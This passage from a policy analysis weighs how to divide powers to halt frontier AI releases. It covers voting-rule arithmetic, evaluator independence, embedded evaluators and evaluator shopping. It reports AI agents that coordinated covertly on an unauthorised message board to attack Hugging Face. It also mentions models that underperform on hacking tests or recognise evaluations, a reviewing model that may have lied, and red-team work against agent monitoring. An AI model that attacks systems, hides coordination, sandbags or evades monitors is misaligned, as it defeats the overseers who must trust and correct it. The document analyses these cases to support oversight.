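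These cases give only limited support for dividing the functions. The nuclear and oil reforms mainly separated safety from promotion or revenue, and the NRC and the offshore safety bureau still write rules, inspect companies and penalise them. The transport reform, the clearest success of the three, was the only one that further separated two of the six functions. It moved the accident investigators out of the department that contained the regulator.

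The history is therefore better evidence for removing conflicts of interest than for having separate agencies examine and decide. The Commerce Department has an obvious conflict because it restricts exports of dangerous technology but must also promote American AI abroad.

### The case against any power to block releases

Some critics think neither design prevents abuse, because any official who can block a model will eventually use that power against a company the government dislikes.

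The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects a vetting power to lead to regulatory capture, political punishment and legal uncertainty. It considers the risk of retaliation especially high for AI because people use models to produce speech. Loesel (2026) makes a similar case in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. He argues that China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement and became a licence once officials started withholding approval. He warns that American officials might first ask a developer to show that its model won't help build cyberweapons, and that a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

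This worry has some basis even for agencies with detailed statutes and scientific staff. In December 2011, the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the Food and Drug Administration's plan to allow the sale of an emergency contraceptive without prescription to buyers of all ages. The courts took 16 months to correct the decision. In April 2013, a federal judge called her action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the agency to lift the restrictions.

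Loesel's alternative is voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) likewise welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves important questions open.

Loesel wrote in May, and events in June exposed a weakness in his proposal. Anthropic had given the government access to Fable 5 before launch, but Commerce still restricted the model three days after its release. Without a statute, officials can still halt models by improvising with export controls and other laws that Congress wrote for different purposes. The Cato Institute partly accepts this. It calls the informal system worse in some ways than formal licensing, which at least requires technical grounds, public reasons and a chance to appeal. It asks Congress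 to set out a regime in law.

Governments also have a practical reason to start early. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that they need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. A government that waits for a crisis may regulate both harshly and badly. The paper favors preparing officials to write good rules later over imposing strict rules now.

Opponents of a statute can still object, with good reason, that unless Congress repeals or limits the older powers, a new halting power gives the president one more power to use against companies. The improvised powers are also legally weak, which protects companies to some extent. A California court has struck down the government's retaliation against Anthropic, and Commerce might have lost a case over the June letter. A clear statute would make the next halt much easier to defend in court, even if its real motive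 was political.

Congress could instead limit the improvised powers without creating anything new, for example by declaring that using a model on an American server is not an export. This would fit Londono's (2026) argument in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies are as urgent as limits on the companies.

This option would prevent some abuses, but nobody would be able to stop Larkfield from releasing Wren. Officials who believed a model could shut down hospitals would probably look for another legal tool, such as the president's emergency economic powers.

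The objection is therefore strong against a statute that adds a halting power to the existing ones, but much weaker against one that replaces them. Congress should expressly make the new procedure the only lawful way to halt a model. A president might still bypass it. The 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance described its procedures as the exclusive means for such wiretaps inside the United States, yet President George W. Bush authorised surveillance outside them after the attacks of September 2001. But an exclusivity clause would at least give a judge, or an official who refused to sign the next letter, a definite rule to rely on.

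### Which functions to separate

The function that benefits most from being separate is investigating afterwards. Investigators may have to conclude that the examiner missed something or that the decider ignored a warning, which is hard to do if they work for either. Speed also matters less once the halt is over.

Appeals benefit almost as much from separation, for the reason the Brownlow Committee gave. An official who has just publicly called a model dangerous will find it hard to admit a week later that it isn't, so the developer needs someone else to hear its appeal quickly.

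Congress should also separate setting the basic standard from deciding individual cases. If legislators say in advance what level of danger justifies a halt, an official has less room to invent a rule for a company he dislikes. Even Landis thought that legislators should settle questions on which large groups of people strongly disagree. How much risk to accept from AI is clearly one of those questions. The technical thresholds change too fast for Congress, so the expert agency should draft and publish them before applying them.

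Dividing the functions could both help and hinder evidence gathering. An examiner with her own budget and the right to publish can report results her government doesn't want to hear, which the nuclear researchers of the early 1970s found difficult to do. But if she and the decision-maker rarely talk, he may misunderstand her findings. Giving the examiners a separate head but having both staffs work in the same secure building might provide enough independence while keeping them in contact.

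Enforcement is weaker when it is separated from the decision to halt. The body that orders a halt knows exactly what the developer must switch off and has a strong interest in checking that the developer has done so. A second agency would have to learn the case first, and each agency could assume that the other was monitoring compliance. The body that orders the halt should still have to go to court to collect large fines.

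Requiring several bodies to agree harms the first emergency order more than any other decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's arrangement since 1980 seems a good model for that order. One named person should be able to issue it within hours, and other people should then decide whether it stands.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Capture, paralysis and political use can all look like ordinary caution or disagreement. Every sign below except the last could have an innocent explanation, so a single case is usually weak evidence.

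| Problem | What an outsider might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials relax a threshold shortly after a big developer's model fails it | The old test was badly designed |
| Capture | Senior examiners regularly leave for jobs at the companies they tested | Few other employers need their skills |
| Paralysis | Reviews pass their deadline without a yes or a no | The model is unusually hard to test |
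| Paralysis | Investigators repeat a warning for years and the regulator keeps studying it | The remedy is expensive or unproven |
| Political use | Two models get similar test results, but officials halt only one | The developers' safeguards differ |
| Political use | Officials write down their reasons only after they have acted | The emergency left no time |
| Political use | The developer must promise something unrelated to safety before officials lift the halt | None that is easy to think of |

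Outsiders need to compare many cases to tell the difference. Congress could require a public log of each review's dates, the threshold applied, the result and the name of the official who decided. The test questions could stay classified.

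## How the number of bodies that can stop a release changes the errors

Congress could divide the work among a testing institute, an audit office and a safety commission, but let only the commission order a halt. It could also let any one of the three order a halt, or require two of them to agree. These arrangements lead to very different mistakes, even if everyone involved is honest and equally skilled.

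*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones: a "polyarchy", in which any one unit can accept a project, and a "hierarchy", in which every unit has to. The same analysis works for halts if the "project" is an order to stop an AI model. A good project is then an order that stops an unsafe model, and a bad one is a wrongful halt.

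According to the 1985 working paper by Sah and Stiglitz, an organisation in which any one unit can veto a project makes the same decisions as one in which every unit must approve it, leaving aside the cost of coordination. So a law that requires a developer to get approval from three agencies leads to the same errors as a law that lets each of three agencies halt a release.

### One, two or three votes for a halt

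Suppose n reviewing bodies examine the evidence on every new model and vote on whether to halt it. Each reviewer votes to halt an unsafe model with probability d and a safe model with probability f. For now, the reviewers are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

- If any one reviewer can halt, an unsafe model gets through only when all of them miss it. They stop 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ of the unsafe models and 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of the safe ones.
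- If all of them must agree to halt, they stop dⁿ of the unsafe models and fⁿ of the safe ones.
- If two of three must agree, write x for either d or f. Exactly two reviewers can flag a model in three ways, each with probability x²(1 − x), and all three flag it with probability x³. The total is 3x² − 2x³.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general formula for any number of reviewers and any number of required votes. The table's values, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, are only illustrative.

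| Who can halt | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| A majority of three | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three together | 51.2% | 0.1% |

Requiring a majority of the three reviewers to halt a release lets through fewer unsafe models and stops fewer safe ones than relying on a single reviewer. Letting any one of the three halt a release catches almost every unsafe model, but it also stops more than a quarter of the safe ones. Requiring all three to agree to a halt almost eliminates wrongful halts, but it lets through nearly half of the unsafe models.

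### What the mistakes cost

The best rule depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 5% of models are unsafe, a missed halt does 100 units of harm, and a wrongful halt does 5. The majority misses 10.4% of unsafe models, which does an expected 0.05 × 0.104 × 100 = 0.52 units of harm per model reviewed. It also stops 2.8% of safe models, which adds 0.95 × 0.028 × 5 = 0.13. The total expected harm is about 0.65 units per model.

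The next table repeats this for each rule, then changes one assumption at a time. A wrongful halt costs 5 throughout.

| Who can halt | 5% unsafe, missed halt costs 100 | 5% unsafe, missed halt costs 1,000 | 0.1% unsafe, missed halt costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.00 | 50.00 | 0.10 |
| Any one of three | 1.33 | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| A majority of three | 0.65 | 5.33 | 0.15 |
| All three together | 2.44 | 24.40 | 0.05 |

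A different rule is best in each scenario. With 5% of models unsafe, majority rule gives the lowest overall loss if each missed halt counts as a loss of between about 7 and 240. Above 240, letting any one reviewer halt a release is better. Above roughly 8,700, halting every model without review gives the lowest loss.

The last column supports critics of halting powers. If only one model in a thousand is unsafe, letting any one reviewer halt a release leads to more than 13 times as much loss as letting nobody do so, and even requiring a majority is slightly worse than allowing no halts. This fits a general result in Sah and Stiglitz that an organisation should require more votes for a project when good projects are rarer. Similarly, more reviewers should have to agree to a halt when unsafe models are rarer.

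People who disagree about how bad the worst missed halt could be will therefore want different voting rules, even if they accept this arithmetic.

### Adding more vetoes

If any one reviewer can halt a release, each new reviewer adds less protection than the last but still adds many wrongful halts. Going from three reviewers to five raises the share of unsafe models they stop from 99.2% to 99.97%, but it also raises the share of safe models they stop from 27.1% to 41.0%.

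The same problem would arise if every American state could halt a release and developers couldn't easily withdraw a model from one state alone. Even if each state wrongly flagged only 1% of safe models, all fifty would together stop 39.5% of them, assuming their errors were independent. Existing state laws don't include the power to halt a release, but if states start adopting it, this is a good argument for federal preemption.

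Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the number should grow more slowly than the committee. A legislature that adds reviewers should therefore also reconsider the voting rule.

Reviewers may also change their standards. An official who knows that her vote alone can stop a release might demand stronger evidence before voting to halt. Suppose each of the three now flags only 60% of unsafe models and 3% of safe ones. If any one of them can halt a release, they stop 93.6% of unsafe models and 8.7% of safe ones, and the expected loss in the first scenario falls from 1.33 to 0.73. The comparison therefore depends on how reviewers respond to the rule. This doesn't show that separate vetoes are better, because reviewers deciding by majority could adjust their standards too. In an example from their 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz found that letting units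 adjust their standards partly reversed an earlier conclusion about when a polyarchy does better than a hierarchy.

The model supports separate vetoes only if missed halts do far more harm than wrongful ones and unsafe AI models aren't very rare. It gives no reason to avoid dividing the functions in other ways, because an examiner who can publish but can't halt a release adds no veto, and neither does a body that investigates afterwards.

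### Reviewers who see the same evidence

The least realistic assumption for frontier models is that the bodies judge independently. Few organisations can test these models well, so three agencies might all read the same CAISI report.

Suppose the three reviewers always make the same decision in half of cases and decide independently in the other half. If any one can halt a release, they stop 89.6% of unsafe models (the average of 80% and 99.2%) and about 18.6% of safe ones (the average of 10% and 27.1%). They make fewer wrongful halts than fully independent reviewers would, but lose much of the protection that justified having three vetoes. If a missed halt counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss rises from 1.69 to about 6.08.

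Adding reviewers also helps only up to a limit. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. A 2002 version of the paper gives the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. More jurors wouldn't help in that case, because they would all see the same hair.

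The equivalent for an AI model might be Wren performing below its true ability in the only hacking test anyone runs. If that happens with 15% of unsafe models, even a hundred excellent reviewers voting by majority will catch only about 85% of them. If any one reviewer can halt a release, a large enough group will catch more than 85%, but only because someone misreads the results and flags a model like Wren by accident. Such mistakes would also halt safe models.

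Two bodies can disagree even when they see the same evidence. *Considering Global Development* compared 176 requests for expedited status that drug companies made to both the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agencies agreed on 63.6% of them. If each agency had granted the same share of requests but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on about half. Agency records for 58 of the disagreements showed that the companies had submitted different data in only seven.

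But such disagreement isn't always a useful check on error. In 13 of the split cases, the main reason was a difference in how the agencies ran their programmes. Their standards of proof can differ widely. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 because it reduced plaques in the brain, while the EMA didn't think the evidence linked that reduction to patients getting better. A third agency reading the same trials would have added another opinion about what to accept as proof without adding any information about the drug.

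For frontier models, paying for a second, different test is therefore probably better than paying a second body to review the first test. One team could attack the model's safeguards while another trains the model to show its full hacking ability.

### Reviewers who relax because others will check

Reviewers may put in less effort if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. When any one of three reviewers can halt a release, each could catch only 42% of unsafe models and together they would still match one careful reviewer who catches 80%. When a halt requires a majority, a smaller drop in effort cancels the benefit of having three reviewers. If each reviewer's rate falls from 80% to 60%, the majority catches only 64.8% of unsafe models, fewer than the careful reviewer would catch alone.

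In two experiments, Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets, as radiologists search for tumours, either alone or in teams of two who inspected one after the other. Neither inspector slacked off when the second couldn't see the first one's marks, but the second inspector spent significantly less time searching when the marks were visible. The teams still found more targets than people working alone in both experiments. These were small laboratory studies of a simple task, but they suggest that AI reviewers should record their own findings before reading anyone else's.

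A similar debate about nuclear plants followed the attacks of September 2001. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that adding guards could make the plants less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation, and reports that a simulation supported two of them. A reply, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objects that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

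Developers as well as reviewers could overcompensate, taking more risks because they feel protected. If Larkfield cut back its own safety work because three public bodies would check Wren anyway, a larger share of the models reaching those bodies might be unsafe. If that share rose from 5% to 10%, the expected loss under majority rule would rise from 0.65 to 1.17.

### Courts and the cost of waiting

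When a court can overturn halts, a halt lasts only if the reviewers order it and the court upholds it. Court review can therefore only lower the number of lasting halts. It removes some wrongful halts and some justified ones, and it does nothing about unsafe models that the reviewers missed.

Suppose the court lifts 70% of wrongful halts and 10% of justified ones. In the first scenario, this lowers the expected loss from 1.33 to 0.92 if any one reviewer can halt a release, but raises it from 0.65 to 1.01 if a majority must agree. The loss rises under majority rule because the court has few wrongful halts to correct and still lifts some justified ones. Letting any one reviewer halt a release therefore becomes slightly better than requiring a majority.

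That result assumes the court rules immediately. If the developer and its customers have already suffered half the harm of a wrongful halt by the time the court lifts it, the loss with separate vetoes is 1.37, slightly worse than with no court. Review by a slow court is therefore a poor reason to worry less about the number of vetoes.

The reviews also delay releases. Suppose each review takes two weeks and each week of delay to a safe model adds 0.2 to the loss, so that a wrongful halt is as bad as a 25-week delay. If three reviewers work at the same time, the delay adds 0.38 to the expected loss. If they work one after another and stop when one flags the model, it adds about 1.03. The difference is as large as the majority's expected loss in the first scenario. Working in sequence also saves little effort, because most models are safe and usually go through all three reviews.

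### Reviewers who vote strategically or dishonestly

The calculations so far assume that each reviewer votes according to what she found. A clever reviewer might vote differently, even if she only wants the right result. If all three must agree to halt, her vote matters only when the other two have flagged the model. If 5% of models are unsafe and two honest reviewers have flagged one that she would clear, it is still about 43% likely to be unsafe. Since failing to halt an unsafe model is 20 times as bad as halting a safe one, she should vote to halt despite her own result.

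*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found that when groups of three and six had to be unanimous to convict, a large fraction of people voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence. Individuals behaved roughly as game theory predicts, but the groups' decisions did not. Real reviewers who all had to agree to a halt would therefore probably order more halts than the simple formula suggests, though it is hard to say how many more.

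A dishonest reviewer does more damage. She might hope for a job in the industry and so never flag a model, or she might flag every model from a company that the president dislikes. The table covers cases in which the other two reviewers are honest and independent.

| Who can halt | Unsafe models stopped if one reviewer never flags | Safe models stopped if one reviewer always flags |
|---|---|---|
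| Any one of three | 96% | 100% |
| A majority of three | 64% | 19% |
| All three together | 0% | 1% |

If any one of the three bodies can halt a release, the others can still act when one reviewer has become too lenient toward the industry, but a reviewer who wants to punish a company can block its release alone. Requiring all three to agree on a halt protects the company against a single hostile reviewer, but it also lets a single lenient reviewer prevent a halt.

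Somebody might also control all three reviewers. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues that this makes sense if a ruler might be dictating the verdict, because judges under orders all vote the same way, while a single dissent suggests that the court is free. Three honest reviewers would all flag the same safe model only once in a thousand cases, so even a small chance of outside orders makes a unanimous vote suspicious. With the figures used here, a unanimous vote to halt is weaker evidence of danger than a two-to-one vote if the chance of outside orders is above about 3.6%.

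An obviously dangerous model ought to get a unanimous vote against release, so unanimity should not be a reason to release it. But the Sanhedrin also had its junior judges vote first, before they could defer to senior colleagues. Reviewers of AI models could similarly submit their votes and reasons separately, before learning what the others or the White House prefer.

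## Who examines the model and who pays them

An examiner who would normally catch 80% of unsafe models may catch fewer if the developer chose her, pays her and can decide not to rehire her. Lawmakers can rely on a government unit, on licensed private auditors, on evaluators who work inside the company, or on certified private bodies that developers join in return for protection from lawsuits.

### A government unit

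Congress funds CAISI, so developers can't dismiss its staff or cut their pay, although the president and the commerce secretary have that kind of power over it. CAISI sees only what developers agree to show it, officials decide what it publishes, and nobody has to act on its findings.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Khan (2026) objected that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

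A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, ten times what CAISI has now. Khan expects expert salaries and classified computing facilities to strain that budget more than computing power, because testing a model takes far less computation than training one. Most people with the right experience have worked at frontier developers and may go back, so CAISI would need rules on conflicts of interest.

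Khan still thinks Congress should seriously consider having the government do the testing itself. Officials usually turn to private assessors when there are too many products to check, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. There are only about five frontier developers, however, and government testers can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But the workload could grow, since each developer has several public and internal models, and Khan accepts that a mixed system might be reasonable.

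For now, a company can also turn down a public examiner. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### Private auditors and what they need to see

Under Illinois's audit requirement, developers will hire their own auditors. Anthropic proposed a similar national arrangement in its June framework. Evaluators would read the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and get reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review of the company's reasoning and redactions. They would have to protect trade secrets and security information, but could otherwise criticise the company freely, including for its conduct during the review.

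Her finding wouldn't stop a release, but it could give a government agency grounds to act. In one version of the proposal, the agency could act only on violations from a specific list, not on its own assessment of the danger. That would prevent officials from inventing a risk to punish a company they dislike, but it would also make the choice of evaluator very important. If Larkfield hired a lenient firm that cleared Wren, the agency might have strong evidence against the model but be unable to act on it unless it could show that the firm had a conflict of interest, was unqualified, or lacked enough time or access.

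An auditor's approval is worth more if she has seen more. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* became the founding framework of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. The paper defines four levels of assurance, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains. At the lowest level, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company tells her. At the second, she sees more internal evidence and examines the company as a whole. The paper sets this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, she checks continuously and should be able to tell if the company is trying to deceive her.

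The levels measure how much an audit can be trusted, not how safe the model is, so Wren could pass the most superficial audit but fail the most thorough one.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

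Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes the case for embedding external evaluators in AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A test just before release misses problems that arise during training and internal use, and outsiders learn little from it about the company's own monitoring. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

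Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without the company's approval, although Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

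On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access is narrower. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, although METR can set its own priorities within it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz says Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

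OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Another term, which may matter more, covers informal remarks. If an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also makes unrecorded failures the hardest to expose.

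None of these evaluators can stop a release. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. They propose paying evaluators from a fund that all the developers contribute to, and giving someone the developer can't dismiss the authority to stop a short list of actions.

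### What METR could investigate in August

OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's request. They are unusually frank about the limits of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

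The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. The investigators couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

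The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the first set of data had gaps and the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It later added almost 1,200, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether important agents were still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. Few outside examiners can test a company's selection of evidence so directly, although OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the message board.

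Other gaps remained:

- The investigators couldn't question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.
- They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.
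- OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could say whether a redaction mattered, and they reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The investigators had neither seen nor verified it, so the public relied largely on OpenAI's account for events outside the dates the investigation covered.

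Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but objected that investigating the next incident would depend on OpenAI's goodwill. One wanted a law that forces companies to accept an investigation once an incident is serious enough. The objection is fair, even though the published findings were unflattering to OpenAI. An investigator who isn't allowed to ask whether the safeguards were adequate can explain what happened, but she can't advise a decision-maker on whether the company should resume its experiments.

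### Certified private bodies

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers choose their examiners. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would write its own safety standards and audit its members annually. In return for joining, a developer would be protected from civil suits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. If a criminal used Wren to attack a hospital, the hospital couldn't sue Larkfield unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue over an attack like the one in July.

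Every developer might join the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke the licence of any body it finds negligent, which would immediately end the protection of all the body's members. A careful developer would therefore avoid a body with careless members.

The threat to revoke a body's licence is less convincing if that body certifies most of the leading developers, because revoking it would expose them all to lawsuits at once. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when they settled a tax-shelter case with KPMG partly because they feared destroying one of the four big accounting firms left. The penalty would be easier to use if there were several bodies of similar size.

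A private body couldn't halt a release under this scheme. It could withdraw the developer's protection from lawsuits, but the developer could still launch the model if it was willing to take that risk.

The table compares CAISI as it works today, Anthropic's June proposal for private auditors, the embedded evaluators of 2026 and Ball's proposal.

| | CAISI | Private auditor | Embedded evaluator | Certified body |
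|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | Commerce Department, if the developer agrees | Developer, from qualified evaluators | Developer | Developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays | Congress | Developer or a pooled fund | Donors, in METR's case | Presumably its members |
| Who can dismiss it | Commerce secretary | Developer, but an agency could object to the replacement | Developer | Developer can leave; the commission can revoke the licence |
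| What it sees | What the developer offers | Unredacted reports and the most capable models | Internal systems, as agreed | What the body's own rules require |
| What it may publish | What officials allow | A full review without confidential details | Reports, after redactions | Its standards; Ball leaves audit reports open |
| Whether its finding binds | No | It can give an agency grounds to act | No | It can cost the developer its legal protection |

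### Enron's auditor and Boeing's own inspectors

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it other services. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for the other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid debts and exaggerated profits. An auditor who had refused to sign would have put both sources of income at risk. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, convicted of obstructing the investigation, stopped auditing public companies the next year. (The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, too late to save the firm.)

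Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it makes independent directors, rather than executives, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The partners in charge of an audit must rotate off it after five years. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. A new board inspects the auditors and is funded by fees that don't depend on any one audit firm's goodwill. The reforms reduced the conflict of interest but didn't remove it, because the audited company still pays for its audit.

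The FAA, a public examiner, had long delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to Boeing's own employees. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

A December 2020 law kept this delegation but tightened it. The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and it can't delegate certain critical new features until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Supervisors who improperly pressure those employees face fines.

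Moving AI audits into government would therefore remove the conflict of interest Andersen had, but not necessarily the one Boeing had. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its measures of AI self-improvement with the developers, who would also supply the measurements. If CAISI lacked the staff to check them, it would depend on the companies much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

### Stopping companies from shopping for an evaluator

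"Evaluator shopping" means looking for the least demanding examiner. It works even if every examiner is honest. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of clearing Wren by mistake, independently of the others. If Larkfield can quietly hire three firms and publish only a favourable report, it has a 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% chance of getting one. A simple defence is to make developers register every evaluation before it starts, so that they can't hide unfavourable reports.

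Anthropic's framework lists several stronger remedies. The most promising are random assignment, in which an agency chooses each developer's examiner, and pooled funding, in which developers pay into a common fund that pays the examiners. Together, they prevent a developer from rewarding a lenient examiner with more work.

Good evidence for this combination comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

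Licensing sets a minimum standard of skill and independence, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed firm. Public ratings make that choice look bad, as long as the agency rates evaluators on the quality of their reasoning and not on how often they fail models. Cooling-off periods stop examiners from taking a job at a company soon after examining it. They also make it harder to recruit examiners in a field with so few experts, because some good candidates won't accept a job that restricts where they can work next.

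Frontier AI has too few qualified evaluators for random assignment to make much difference yet. If only METR can do a particular assessment, random assignment will always select METR. Anthropic recommended these remedies in June and picked its own evaluators in October, when no independent body yet existed to assign them.

### Auditing without an accepted test

In Gujarat, a second inspector could check the first by measuring emissions from the same chimney. Nobody has a comparable measurement for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan's most serious criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that its evaluations, thresholds and audits all depend on measurements that don't exist. Until they do, yearly audits might only check whether a company follows its own rules, as in Illinois.

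Anthropic's attempts to estimate how much AI speeds up its own research show the difficulty. Its February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had published the promised report would have missed all of this.

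Khan accepts that developers have to help design the tests, since they employ most of the experts. She wants a public body to write and publish the final version, and independent researchers to validate it. She warns Congress against overriding state AI laws before the federal tests work, because that could leave a period with neither state laws nor working federal tests. Companies could address excessive redactions by filing a complete confidential version of each report with a regulator.

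Examiners can start before a perfect test exists. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo is examining the claim that models haven't tried to subvert their controls during internal use. One clear attempt would disprove the claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it's true.

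Examiners can also test a company's safeguards. In 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A METR employee had earlier done the same at Anthropic, with similar results. A legislature could require such exercises now. They would show whether a company would notice a model escaping its control, though not how likely an escape is.

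### Signs of a captured examiner

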